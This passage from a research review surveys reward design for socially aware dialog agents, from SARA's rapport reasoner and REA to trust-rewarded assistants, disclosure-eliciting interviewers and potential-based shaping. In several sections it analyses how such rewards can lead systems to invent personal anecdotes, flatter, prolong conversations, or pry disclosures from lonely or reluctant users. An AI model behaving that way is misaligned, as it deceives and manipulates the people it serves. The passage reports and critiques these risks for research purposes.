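Zhao and colleagues kept attention and coordination as components of rapport but replaced positivity with "face", a person's wish to be approved of and recognized for their good qualities. They found it hard to code positivity in the recordings separately from its role in face. Strangers tended to be polite. When one said he might like to be a chef, the other said he would think about that too. Friends were ruder, and one described the other's sunburn-prone neck as swollen and ugly. In the group's earlier work,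 rudeness was associated with more learning between friends and less between strangers. Their explanation is that strangers rely on general rules of politeness, while friends have worked out their own rules and can show that they belong together by jointly breaking the general ones.

The model updates its representation of both speakers after every turn. It evaluates moves in pairs, so the effect of a personal remark depends on the reply. If one speaker reveals something personal and the other answers in kind, face and coordination both improve. If the other answers with an attack, both decline.

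This is a problem for a reward given as soon as the system has spoken. In *Towards a Computational Architecture of Dyadic Rapport Management for Virtual Agents*, Papangelis, Zhao and Cassell (2014) proposed that the system predict how the user should react and then compare the prediction with what happened. They planned to infer the reward from recordings using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what goals would explain people's behavior. They also proposed learning separate task and social policies to keep the problem manageable, but the two policies might then call for incompatible actions in the same turn. They left that conflict for later work and reported no test of the design.

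### Seven strategies and no learned reward

The group's next system did not learn from a reward. *Cognitive-Inspired Conversational-Strategy Reasoner for Socially-Aware Agents* (Romero, Zhao and Cassell, 2017) describes the "social reasoner" of SARA, an animated assistant that recommended sessions and people to conference attendees. Another component decided what SARA should do next, and the reasoner decided how SARA should say it.

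SARA could choose from seven strategies: reveal something about itself, ask the user to do the same, refer to a shared experience, give praise, follow social norms, break them, or acknowledge what the user had said. A greeting that follows the norms might be "Hi, I am Steve. May I ask your name?" and one that breaks them might be "Hey buddy!"

The reasoner is a network with one node for each strategy. Each node lists the conditions that suit its strategy and the strategy's expected effects. Breaking a norm, for example, suits a conversation with high rapport that has gone on for a while. A node receives activation from facts that match its conditions and from the goal of building rapport. Nodes also pass activation to one another when one strategy's expected effect is another's condition, which lets the reasoner plan a few moves ahead. It might follow norms at first, then reveal something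 personal, then offer praise. The reasoner uses the most active strategy whose conditions are met and whose activation passes a threshold.

Romero and colleagues set the strengths of these connections using earlier guidelines and experiments. A matching fact adds 68 units of activation and a goal adds 42, so the current situation has more influence than the goal. The conditions came from theory and from an analysis of 228 sessions, held at World Economic Forum meetings, in which a human operator chose SARA's lines.

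The paper's main result is a 35.4% gain in rapport. In the operator-run sessions, rapport averaged 5.65 out of 7 for turns that used one of the strategies and 3.17 for turns that used none. The 2.48-point difference is 35.4% of the seven-point scale, but a 78% increase over the lower score.

Neither figure measures the reasoner's performance, because a person chose the strategies and when to use them. If the operator saved jokes and praise for moments when the user was already smiling, those turns would score higher even if the jokes and praise had no effect. The users were real, but a fair test would have compared SARA with the reasoner on and off, using different users for each condition, and measured an outcome other than rapport.

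### What happened when SARA met the public

Pecune, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Field Trial Analysis of Socially Aware Robot Assistant*, studied 69 people who each used SARA for about five minutes at a large conference. The social components now ran automatically. An operator still approved the task decisions, because the group didn't want the system to make serious errors in front of chief executives and politicians.

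Four raters practiced on the same 20 slices until they agreed reasonably well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each then rated a quarter of the data, so most slices have a score from only one rater.

Rapport averaged 4.21 out of 7, near the middle of the scale, and was slightly more likely to fall than rise during a session. Pecune and colleagues suggest that five minutes was too short to get past politeness, especially with people who have a public image to protect.

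SARA made 203 recommendations, and attendees accepted about 46% of them by agreeing to a message or taking a picture of the screen. The acceptance rate did not correlate significantly with average rapport or with whether rapport rose. This weakens the case for using rapport as a shortcut to task success, although session averages ranged only from 2.92 to 5.73, and a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. Longer conversations didn't have higher rapport either.

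The clearest correlations were that rapport was lower when SARA talked much more than the attendee (−0.50) and when SARA took longer to reply (−0.34). Shorter and faster replies might therefore improve rapport more than better-chosen praise would. The correlations can't confirm this, because an attendee who was already bored may have said little and left SARA to do the talking.

The study tested SARA with real people and counted what they accepted. But it had no version of SARA without the social reasoner, so it can't show whether the strategies helped. Pecune and colleagues also noted that the reasoner changed only SARA's style, not the course of the conversation. They proposed using reinforcement learning to make task decisions depend on rapport.

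### A tutor that uses rapport but isn't paid for it

In *Socially-Conditioned Task Reasoning for a Virtual Tutoring Agent* (2018), Zhao, Madaio and colleagues tried this for algebra lessons. They had 30 hours of recordings of 22 pairs of students aged 12 to 15 tutoring each other, and crowd workers had rated the rapport in each 30-second slice. The policy chose the tutor's next move, such as giving a hint or asking for the next step.

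The tutor's state included rapport, but its reward came from learning, so flattery could raise the reward only by helping the student learn. The tutor earned 1 point for each solved problem. It gained another 10 at the end if the student scored higher on the final test than on the first, and lost 10 if the student scored lower.

The expected reward was 3.59 without rapport in the state, 6.34 with rapport, and 6.61 with praise and self-disclosure as well. These are estimates from the model of how well its policies would do, and comparing them favors the larger state. This is because extra information can't lower the best reward a policy could earn, and splitting a small collection of lessons into finer categories makes it easier to mistake chance success for a good strategy.

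Zhao and colleagues also checked their policies against lessons held out of training. If a policy is good, students should have learned more in lessons where the human tutor happened to act as the policy would. The correlation between this match and learning was 0.59 for a policy that remembered the whole lesson and 0.14 for one that looked only at the current state. What real students learned is a better measure than predicted reward, but both policies used rapport, so the comparison shows the value of memory rather than of rapport. The group had not yet tried the tutor with students.

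### Simulated users who may not want to chat

To put rapport in the reward itself, the group needed simulated users to train the agent with, which Jain, Pecune, Matsuyama and Cassell (2018) built in *A User Simulator Architecture for Socially-Aware Conversational Agents*. These users had conversational goals as well as task goals. One user's goal might be to get to know the agent, and another's might be only to get a recommendation. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the simulator also included a component that estimated rapport.

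In 2020, Pecune et al. used simulated users like these to find out what kind of conversation produces rapport. A 2022 correction added Jain, the first author of the simulator paper, as an author. The researchers first had an agent that followed hand-written rules talk to the simulator in dialog acts. Crowd workers turned these exchanges into readable conversations by writing sentences for both sides. The researchers then gave each conversation a single rapport score and compared the scores with what each party had been trying to do.

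Rapport was higher when both parties tried to build it, and also when neither did. It was lower when only one of them tried.

This result rules out the most obvious social reward, a bonus for each friendly or personal remark. An invented example shows why. Suppose that the four combinations produce these rapport scores out of 7:

| | User wants to chat | User wants only the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to build rapport | 5 | 3 |
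| Agent keeps to the task | 3 | 5 |

If half of all users want to chat, an agent that is always friendly and one that never is both average 4. Friendly talk adds two points for the users who want to chat and takes two away from the rest, so its effect doesn't show in the average.

If only one user in ten wants to chat, constant friendliness gets an average rapport score of 3.2, while keeping to the task gets 4.8. A bonus for friendly remarks would still push the agent toward constant friendliness, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the user wants to chat, so the agent would earn more reward as rapport got worse.

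Using the rapport score itself as the reward fixes part of this. An agent that can't tell users apart would learn to keep to the task, which suits nine people in ten. To score 5 with everyone, it also needs the user's conversational goal, or a good estimate of it, in its state. With the scores in the table, it should be friendly when the estimated probability that the user wants chat is above 50%. If unwanted chat lowered rapport to 2, while missing chat still lowered it only to 3, that threshold would rise to 60%.

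Pecune et al. based their social reward on this finding. According to Kraus et al., the full reward combined estimated rapport with measures of the task, and the agent could use small talk and self-disclosure. Training combined supervised learning, in which a system imitates examples, with reinforcement learning. In the final test, the version that adapted to users' goals did better, much as we would expect from the table.

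The reasoning behind the finding is stronger than the evidence for it. Both parties in the conversations were programs, so the scores measure how an exchange came across to an observer, not what a participant felt. An observer may find it awkward when one side keeps making friendly remarks and the other ignores them. That would fit the idea of coordination, and also Zhao and colleagues' view that a remark gets its value from the reply. But real users change more readily than simulated ones. Someone who only wanted a recommendation may warm to a good joke, and an agent rewarded for matching the user could learn never to try one.

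The final test also used simulated users, and both versions came from the same training framework, so it doesn't show that an agent trained with the social reward serves people better than one trained on the task alone.

Cassell's laboratory is now combining large language models with its theories of rapport and with reinforcement learning. Articulab's *Rapport management in conversational agents* lists a tendency to agree too much with users among the models' weaknesses. Constant agreement provides plenty of positivity, but if Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal are right, positivity matters less to rapport the longer two parties have known each other.

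### Trust as a reward

Kraus and colleagues used users' trust as a reward. Trust is easier to collect than rapport because only the user has to report it. They wanted to train an assistant that offers help without being asked, which can save time but which people may resent, as they did with Microsoft's office assistant Clippit.

They used a game in which the user ran a company and made 12 decisions, such as whom to hire as manager. At each step the assistant could wait for a request, mention that it had a suggestion, make the suggestion, or make the decision itself. The team first had 308 people play with a simple version of the assistant and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5 at every step. They used this data to build simulated users and train a model that predicted trust.

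The reward at each step had three parts:

reward = trust + success + speed

Kraus and colleagues gave trust the largest range of rewards because they cared about it most. The system gained 20 points for a predicted trust score of 5 and 10 points for a 4, got nothing for a 3, and lost 10 points for a 2 and 20 for a 1. The reward for success was 15 points for an above-average decision, 10 for an average one, 5 for a below-average one and nothing for the worst. The system gained another 10 points if a step took no longer than average.

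They trained the policy on 25,000 simulated games and then ran 500 more with each strategy. In the table, efficiency is the success score divided by the time taken. Cooperation is the team's own measure, calculated as efficiency multiplied by trust.

| Strategy | Efficiency | Trust (1 to 5) | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.359 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| Always wait for a request | 0.292 | 3.18 | 0.96 |
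| Always mention a suggestion | 0.296 | 3.01 | 0.91 |
| Always make the suggestion | 0.302 | 2.97 | 0.92 |
| Always take the decision | 0.389 | 2.46 | 0.97 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.318 | 3.14 | 1.05 |

The policy trained to win trust earned slightly less of it than an assistant that never volunteered anything, although the difference was not significant. The policy was more efficient, however. It most often only mentioned that it had a suggestion (38% of steps), and it made the decision itself in 25% and waited in 23%.

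The size of the reward helps explain this. Each point of trust counts for 10 points of reward, so an average trust of 3.10 adds about 1 point per step, and the silent assistant's 3.18 adds about 1.8. A quick, above-average decision adds 25. Simulated users' trust stayed so close to the middle of the scale that pleasing them added little reward, even though trust had the widest range in theory. The penalty for low trust had a larger effect, since always taking the decision gave an average trust of 2.46 and a loss of about 5.4 points per step.

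All of the results came from simulated users, and the reward included every quantity in the table. The trust model was fairly weak. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.53, compared with 0.2 for guessing, though most of its errors were near misses. The study didn't include a learned policy without the trust reward, so it's unclear how much of the balance between speed and trust came from rewarding trust.

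The assistant in this game was also an expert that could look up how the game scored each option, so people were right to trust it. An assistant that is sometimes wrong would earn the same 20 points if a user trusted it, whether its advice was good or bad.

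## Small talk and self-disclosure: rewarding the behaviour or its effect

Small talk is conversation on safe, general subjects that does not advance the task, and self-disclosure is telling the other party something personal about oneself. People use both to build rapport. Rewarding a dialog system simply for chatting or telling stories about itself would make sense only if these acts reliably benefited users, even when the speaker is a machine. Designers may be tempted to use such rewards because a program can count these acts far more easily than it can measure rapport.

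### How strangers get to personal subjects

Small talk usually starts with something both people can see, such as the weather or the room. According to Cassell and Bickmore's *Negotiated Collusion* (2003), it eases strangers into a conversation and lets them show interest in each other by agreeing on something harmless. It can also reveal useful facts. For example, a real estate agent who learns that a client is expecting a baby knows to look for a larger home. Sometimes the content hardly matters, as when two people agree twice that it's a pleasant morning and settle into a conversational rhythm without exchanging any information.

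According to Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory (1973), people grow closer as their self-disclosure increases in breadth and depth. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes breadth as the variety of topics and the detail and time given to each, and depth as how personal the information seems. People often reciprocate, answering a personal remark with one of similar depth. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,656 recorded conversations in which people typically moved from safe small talk to more personal themes, and their mood improved as they did. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) notes that disclosure and liking reinforce each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

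The order of topics in a conversation matters. It is rude for a stranger in the street to ask how much money you have in the bank, but a real estate agent has to ask something similar sooner or later. Cassell and Bickmore proposed that a computer could use small talk to prepare users for such questions.

### A real estate agent who chats

REA was a life-sized animated real estate agent on a projection screen. Before REA asked about money, its planner estimated whether the conversation had become familiar enough. If it hadn't, REA chatted about the weather or the laboratory first. Its designers set the planner's weights by hand rather than having the system learn from a reward. After many of its small-talk lines, REA registered only that the user had replied, not what they said.

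Cassell and Bickmore tested REA on 31 people, mostly students. Some talked to a version that talked only about the task, which took 36 turns, and others to a version with added small talk, which took 48. A hidden operator ran both from scripts, so speech recognition errors did not affect the result. REA showed each person two apartments. The second cost 50% more than they had said they could afford, but REA told them the price was negotiable.

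Overall, people thought the chatty REA was more knowledgeable and better informed. Small talk raised extroverts' trust in REA to about the same level as introverts' trust, which barely changed. Extroverts also found the chatty version more satisfying and felt that it knew them better, while introverts rated the business-only version higher on both. People who often took the initiative in the conversation tended to find the chatty version more engaging, and more passive people tended to prefer the business-only version on this measure. Taking the initiative was unrelated to extroversion.

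Small talk had no significant effect on how much people offered for the apartment. Cassell and Bickmore had expected trust to raise the offers.

The personality results come from small groups, about eight people each if the split was even, and from many separate measures, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The chatty version was also a third longer, and introverts may simply dislike longer conversations. Still, the pattern fits Pecune et al.'s later finding that friendliness lowers rapport when only one side wants it.

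### A chatbot with a social life

In *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ravichander and Black (2018) tested whether people respond to a machine's self-disclosure with their own. Their chatbot ran on Amazon's Alexa speakers as part of a university competition, and 1,507 people talked to it over three days. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of two versions. One talked about its day and told a personal anecdote in its greeting, while the other disclosed nothing until later, and then only about subjects such as movies and TV shows.

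A user's remark counted as self-disclosure only if it was voluntary. If the chatbot asked whether a user had seen the movie *Arrival*, answering "yes" did not count, but adding that it was their favorite did.

When the chatbot's greeting included a disclosure as well as a question, 56.5% of users disclosed something in return, compared with 35.5% when it only asked the question. Over whole conversations, users disclosed something after 21.6% of the chatbot's disclosures and 7.4% of its other turns. The greeting comparison is stronger evidence because users were assigned a greeting at random. Later in the conversation, the chatbot may have made its disclosures at moments that already invited a personal reply.

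A classifier supplied the labels for these figures, and one of its inputs was whether the chatbot had just disclosed something. Some of the apparent reciprocity could therefore come from the classifier having learned to associate the chatbot's disclosure with the user's. But a person labeled the 319 conversations that users rated, and in those the figures at the greeting were 62.6% and 44.4%. The gap is only slightly smaller, so the effect is probably real.

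Users who disclosed more about themselves did not like the chatbot more. The correlation between how much users disclosed and whether they wanted to talk to it again was 0.01. The fifth of conversations with the most disclosure received an average rating of 3.14 out of 5, and the fifth with the least received 3.13. Users who opened up at the start talked for longer (37 turns, compared with 32) and went on disclosing more than others, but this may be because they were more talkative people rather than because of the chatbot.

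*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites other work in which a chatbot's self-disclosure increased people's satisfaction and their intention to use it again, but these benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and appropriate.

Ravichander and Black call any self-disclosure by a dialog system disingenuous, since users know that a machine has no feelings or experiences. In one illustrative exchange, their chatbot says it has been catching up with friends who just got married. Users responded to such stories much as they would have responded to a person's.

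### What earns the reward

Designers can reward a system for its own small talk and disclosures, for the effect these have on the user, or for what the user reveals in return. *Enhancing Self-Disclosure In Neural Dialog Models By Candidate Re-ranking* (2021) describes a system that re-ranks possible replies to increase its own self-disclosure. This is close to the first option, although the system doesn't use reinforcement learning.

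Suppose someone with four minutes to catch a train asks which platform it leaves from. A system rewarded for small talk will mention the weather. If the reward is based on the user's mood instead, the system can learn to answer at once, as long as the measure of mood detects impatience. But if mood is measured by the length of the conversation, every delay increases the reward. Rewarding the system for obtaining personal information gives it a reason to ask where the user is going and whom they will see there.

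All three rewards can encourage a system to invent anecdotes. A machine has no personal life to describe, so a bonus for telling personal stories rewards it for making them up. Rewarding the effect doesn't solve this, because the Alexa results suggest that invented stories get people talking. A reward for users' disclosures would favor the stories for the same reason. Designers who want an honest system have to restrict what it may say about itself or penalize falsehoods separately.

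The most troubling case is a lonely user who begins to confide in the system. If designers reward the effect on the user, it matters a great deal when they measure it, because someone may feel better that evening but regret a week later what they told a company. If designers reward the information itself, the system gets the most reward from people who have a lot to disclose and nobody else to confide in. It doesn't have to press them for it. *Tailored to you* notes that a responsive, validating AI can act as an "opener", psychologists' term for a person whose attentiveness leads others to share intimate things.

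The objection to rewarding a system for eliciting self-disclosure is partly technical, since disclosure was unrelated to ratings in the Alexa study and is therefore a poor proxy for satisfaction. The ethical objection would remain even if the correlation were better, because the user takes the questions as a sign of interest and has not agreed to be questioned so that the system can earn reward. Cassell and Bickmore raised a similar concern in 2003, writing that users should know what cues such an agent uses and that, before the technology became widespread, designers needed to decide when an agent may try to manipulate a relationship.

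### Chatting to keep the audience

The movie-promotion system in *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content*, by Yu, Black and Rudnicky (2017), learned when to chat and when to promote a superhero movie. At each turn, it chose among promotional lines and social replies. The reward was a weighted sum of four measures:

- **Appropriateness:** whether each reply fitted the conversation, according to a predictor that was right 73% of the time, when guessing the more common answer would be right 50% of the time.
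- **Depth:** whether at least ten turns in a row stayed on one topic, according to a predictor that was right 72.7% of the time (63.6% for guessing).
- **Information gain:** the number of different words that either party used.
- **Length:** the number of turns, on the assumption that people who like the system stay longer.

None of these measures rewards small talk directly or includes users' opinions. Information gain comes closest to rewarding the system's own behavior, because the system's vocabulary counts toward the score. Conversation length is meant to capture an effect on the user, but the "user" in training was A.L.I.C.E., an older rule-based chatbot with no reason to end a conversation.

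The researchers then recruited 150 crowd workers, who could talk for as long as they wanted, and collected 50 conversations with each of three versions.

| Version | Average turns | Task success | Self-rated engagement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional lines only | 5.3 | 23% | 2.3 |
| With chat, policy considers last three turns | 13.0 | 70% | 4.0 |
| With chat, policy considers whole conversation | 15.8 | 78% | 4.4 |

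These differences are large and were measured with real people, and the engagement ratings were not part of the reward. Success, however, meant that the user had received all eight promotional lines, which is what the movie's distributor would want. The users had no task of their own, and chat kept them in the conversation long enough to hear the rest of the pitch.

The promotional lines also contain invented anecdotes. In one, the system says a friend just saw the movie and thought it much better than the last one. In another, it says it cried when Iron Man came back alive. It also suggests seeing the movie together, and most of the 90 people it invited said yes. The system's designers wrote these lines, and the policy learned only when to use them.

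The experiment shows that having social replies available helped, but it does not show that rewarding sociability did. All three versions learned from a reward, and the version without chat also lacked the social replies. The promotional system often had nothing suitable to say when a user went off topic, so part of the gain may have come from being able to answer at all. A version that chose its social replies by a simple rule would have helped to separate the effect of having the replies from the effect of rewarding sociability.

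In *Combining chat and task-based multimodal dialogue for more engaging HRI*, Papaioannou and Lemon (2017) used reinforcement learning to combine chat and tasks in a robot. They trained the policy in simulation and then tested it with real users, who had longer conversations with it than with a version that followed hand-written rules. Papaioannou and Lemon took this as a sign that the learned mixture was more engaging. It may have been, but conversations also get longer when a robot is slower to help with the user's task.

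Papaioannou, Dondrup and colleagues (2017) relied less on length in a follow-up, *Hybrid chat and task dialogue for more engaging hri using reinforcement learning*. They gave real users a robot that could carry out tasks and chat about subjects outside them. Users rated it as more pleasant and closer to what they had expected than a task-only version, and task completion did not fall significantly. This is better evidence that chat did users some good, although this study also compared only having chat with not having it.

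### A museum guide with two goals

In *Adapting conversational strategies in information-giving human-agent interaction*, Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2022) included the user's engagement directly in the reward. Their animated guide, Camille, told visitors about paintings and could joke or give a personal opinion. Some simulated visitors wanted only information, some wanted only social talk, and some liked both.

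To estimate engagement, the guide used a model trained on filmed conversations between experts and novices. Smiles and open arms were the strongest signs of high engagement in these films. The model's typical error was more than one level on a five-level scale. The reward combined the following parts:

| Goal | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Guide gives n pieces of information | −200 + 400(n − 3)/3, up to 200 |
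| Task | Guide finishes a topic | 2 |
| Task | Visitor walks away | −200 |
| Task | Conversation reaches turn t | −0.001e^(0.3t) |
| Social | Engagement is 0.5 or higher | 0.01(e^(2 × engagement) − 1) |
| Social | Engagement is below 0.5 | engagement − 0.5 |
| Social | Engagement changes | new level − old level |
| Social | Guide asks a question at the wrong time | −0.5 |
| Social | Guide uses the same social strategy twice in a row | −1,000 |

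Galland and colleagues designed this reward to balance the two goals, but it rewards information far more than engagement. Giving six pieces of information instead of three adds 400 points. A turn of perfect engagement adds about 0.06, so twenty such turns add about 1.3, and the reward for changes in engagement can add at most one more point over a whole conversation. The guide discounts later rewards heavily, at 0.8 per turn, but 200 points ten turns away are still worth about 21, so engagement affects the total reward mainly because a bored visitor might leave.

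After training, average engagement was 0.63 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.60 for a guide that chose its strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Engagement rose for visitors who wanted information, with or without social talk, but fell for those who wanted only social talk. Galland and colleagues explain that the two goals conflict for these visitors, because chatting doesn't deliver information. The amounts in the table suggest that the policy favoured information because entertaining such a visitor earned almost nothing, while cutting the information short could lose hundreds of points. The guide did use fewer task-oriented strategies with them, but not significantly more jokes or opinions.

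The simulator's rules limit what the rise to 0.63 can show. A simulated visitor's engagement rose when the guide's strategy matched the visitor's preferences, and fell when it didn't or when the guide repeated itself. The policy learned these rules fairly well, but nobody knows whether real museum visitors follow them. There was also no comparison with a guide trained without the engagement reward.

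For a further study, Galland and colleagues recruited 120 people to watch videos of Camille talking to a simulated visitor. Subtitles showed the visitor's words, and a dial showed its engagement. After problems with data collection and the removal of outliers, 82 people remained in the analysis. They rated conversations with the trained guide about the same as those with the random one. The difference closest to statistical significance was that the trained guide seemed warmer with visitors who wanted social talk (p = 0.07), possibly because it smiled more at visitors it took to be sociable.

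### Rewarding what the user reveals

Some systems earn points when the user gives them information, for widely varying purposes. In *Personalizing a Dialogue System with Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a sales system received 0.1 points when the user supplied information and 1 point when the user paid. It lost 0.05 points per turn, so it gained little by asking for more than the order required.

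*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a language model for learning about the user, so that it can adapt to them. Like the step-by-step rewards of El Asri and colleagues, the bonus is the change in an estimated value. In theory, adding such a bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, so it should not give the model a lasting incentive to pry. In a conversation that ends, however, the value of the last state still counts, and here that value reflects how much the model has learned about the user. Unless designers set that final value to zero, the bonus still rewards the model for gathering information.

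In *You Impress Me* (2020), two chatbots talk to each other and receive a reward for how well each comes to perceive the other's persona. The personas belong to programs, so no person's privacy is at stake.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, reward a system for drawing out facts that people may want to hide. They sort these facts into favorable, neutral and negative, where negative facts could harm the person's image, legal standing or well-being. The system plays a lawyer and chooses among questioning styles, from open-ended to confrontational. The confrontational style points out gaps in the client's story. The reward is the share of the remaining gap in its knowledge that each answer closes:

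reward = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

If an early answer reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.4, it earns 0.2. A later answer that reduces it from 0.1 to 0.08 also earns 0.2, for a fifth as much progress. The formula keeps the system learning late in a conversation, but it also gives the most reward per unit of progress for the last facts the client discloses, which are likely to be the ones the client most wanted to keep back.

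The clients were language models playing defendants in Chinese criminal cases, with instructions that discouraged them from revealing unfavorable facts. By the end of the conversations, the learned policy scored higher than any single questioning style. The score, like the reward, measured how closely each extracted fact matched something in the case record. Because the score was an average over the extracted facts, a system that extracted one fact perfectly could outscore one that extracted ten approximately.

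A client usually has good reason to be open with their own lawyer. But the reward doesn't depend on whom the system serves, so a prosecutor or an insurer could use the same policy. Wang and colleagues recommend informed consent and say that a licensed professional should make the final decisions.

In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) say openly that their agents serve an institution rather than the user. They collected 2,281 real interviews, including oral histories and court hearings, and trained language models on 1,824 of them. Each question earned one point for every new name, event or other item in the answer. A question would earn three points if someone answered with the names of two brothers and a hometown, but might earn none if they said they had been lonely for years, so the reward favors detail over intimacy. The agents have not yet interviewed anyone. Crowd workers who read their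 questions rated them 3.45 out of 5 for probing effectiveness, below the human interviewers' questions (3.71) and those of a language model that had only been given instructions (4.17).

De Lima and Yang warn of leading questions and undue influence, and recommend consent, human monitoring and collecting no more data than necessary, but their reward does not cover any of this. The agent gets zero points when a person politely declines to answer, just as it does when a person has nothing to tell.

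## Emotion read from users' faces, voices and words

A displayed emotion is what a person's face, voice or words show, such as a smile, an impatient tone or a typed "haha". It can differ from what the person feels, since people smile to be polite and hide their annoyance from strangers. The person's opinion of the system is separate from both. A caller to a timetable service may sound angry because their bus is late, even though the service is working perfectly, and a user who laughs at a robot's mistake may never want to use it again.

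Two joke-telling robots in Akalin and Loutfi's survey show the difference between a display of emotion and a judgement. Weber and colleagues (2018) rewarded their robot for the listener's smiles and laughter, whereas Addo and Ahamed (2014) had listeners tell theirs whether each joke was "very funny", "funny", "indifferent" or "not funny". A system that treats a display as a judgement can learn the wrong behavior. In another study in the survey, a robot read out summaries of scientific documents and earned 1, 0 or −1 for each sentence, depending on whether a classifier labeled the listener's face as showing like, neutrality or dislike. A listener who frowned in concentration, or at an unwelcome finding, would have taught the robot to drop a sentence that belonged in the summary.

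Designers use the emotion users display because it is available at every turn and requires no effort from the user. Some of the first work on emotion in dialog systems used it only to speed up learning, which is slow when the main reward comes at the end of a conversation.

### Adding a signal without changing the goal

Reward shaping, which gives a system extra rewards along the way, can easily teach it the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for progress toward a goal and learned to ride in circles, because each loop let it collect the reward for approaching the goal again. A dialog system that gets a bonus whenever the user's mood improves, and no penalty when the mood worsens, could similarly learn to repeatedly annoy users and then apologize.

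Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this, which they set out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such as how happy the user appears to be. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

on top of the normal reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a conversation of T turns, the discounted extras add up to

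γᵀψ(final state) − ψ(first state)

because the potentials in between cancel, as the state values did in El Asri and colleagues' step-by-step rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that a user starts out neutral (0), becomes annoyed (−0.5), cheers up (0.5) and leaves. The designer sets the potential at the end of the conversation to zero.

| Turn | Potential before and after | Extra reward | After discounting |
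|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −0.5 | −0.475 | −0.475 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0 | −0.5 | −0.451 |
| Total | | | 0 |

The extra rewards in a conversation that kept the user delighted throughout would also add up to zero. If every possible conversation gets the same total extra reward, the extras don't change which policy is best.

For this to hold, the final potential must be zero; otherwise the system is rewarded for how the user looks at the end. The policy must not be able to influence the first potential, and the shaping formula and the learning algorithm must use the same discount factor. The system must also use the same reading of each moment both times it appears in the sum. If a camera's software scores a face as 0.5 when the turn begins and revises this to 0.2 before the next turn, the terms no longer cancel. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further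 assumptions about the task, no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, except one that rescales the original reward.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. Shaping therefore helps by giving the learner a first guess about which states are promising. The learner learns faster if the guess is good and, with enough experience, corrects it if it is bad.

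An emotional signal added in this way can speed up learning, but it can't make the user's feelings a goal in themselves. With γ at 0.95, keeping a user at a potential of 1 for another turn earns −0.05, while keeping a miserable user at −1 earns +0.05. If a curt policy and a kind one both complete the task in six turns, their total rewards are equal. This protects against a system that flatters users instead of helping them, but designers who want training to favor the kind policy have to make feelings part of the goal and accept the risk that the system will pursue them in unwanted ways.

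### A tourist guide with simulated cues

Ferreira and Lefèvre (2013), in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*, tried potential-based shaping on a system that gave information about bars, hotels and restaurants in an imaginary town. The main reward was 20 points for success, minus one point per turn. The shaping potential represented the user's reaction on a five-step scale from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive).

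In one sample conversation, the user wants a bar in the east of town that serves beer. The system first hears "wine", the user corrects it, and the system asks whether beer is right, at which point the potential is 0.5. The system then explains that no bar in the east serves beer, but suggests one near the castle. The potential rises to 1, and the extra reward is

0.95 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.45

In their experiments, Ferreira and Lefèvre multiplied the social reward by 4, so a step like this would have earned 1.8 points, more than the penalty for a turn.

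A real person might have been disappointed to hear that there was no such bar in the east. The simulated user had no face or voice, and the researchers computed its "social" cues from its internal list of things still to say. Having many items left on the list, having a long conversation and having to repeat something each counted as negative, while filling in more details of the request counted as positive. These cues measure progress on the task, which smiles and frowns reveal much less reliably.

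With these cues, the system needed about 100 training conversations to reach a level that took about 200 without them. Negative cues alone seemed to help slightly, and positive cues alone did slightly worse than no cues, but both differences were within the margin of error.

Ferreira and Lefèvre then made the conditions harder. The system misunderstood 20% of what users meant, 10% of the final judgments of whether a conversation had succeeded were wrong, and some of the social cues were reversed at random. Each policy was trained on 400 conversations.

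| Social cues | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| All correct | 93.4% |
| 10% reversed | 93.7% |
| 20% reversed | 92.5% |
| 30% reversed | 91.7% |
| 40% reversed | 91.3% |
| 50% reversed | 89.3% |

The cues helped little once more than 30% of them were wrong. With 40% reversed, the system learned more slowly than the one without cues and was behind it after 200 conversations. At 50%, the cues contain no information, and the success rate fell below that of the system without them. The theory concerns the best possible policy, so these results don't contradict it. A misleading first guess can still do harm if training stops before experience has corrected it.

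The theory also requires the final potential to be zero, which Ferreira and Lefèvre do not mention. If the final potential is not zero, some reward is left over. Completing the task was one of their positive cues, so any leftover reward would mostly have favored the same behavior as the main reward. With real smiles as cues, leftover reward could favor a pleasant dialog that failed at the task over a dull one that completed it.

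Ferreira and Lefèvre suggested that a cooperative person, such as the system's designer, could train a dialog system in its first 100 to 200 conversations by nodding or using a particular tone of voice. Their later paper, *Reinforcement-learning based dialogue system for human–robot interactions with socially-inspired rewards* (2015), develops this into explicit positive and negative feedback, given as hints about progress on the task. It also uses the rewards to adapt the policy to different kinds of users, and adds trials in which real people talked to a robot. Deliberate feedback avoids much of the problem of interpreting faces, because the trainer means it as a judgement.

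### Robots that respond to children's faces

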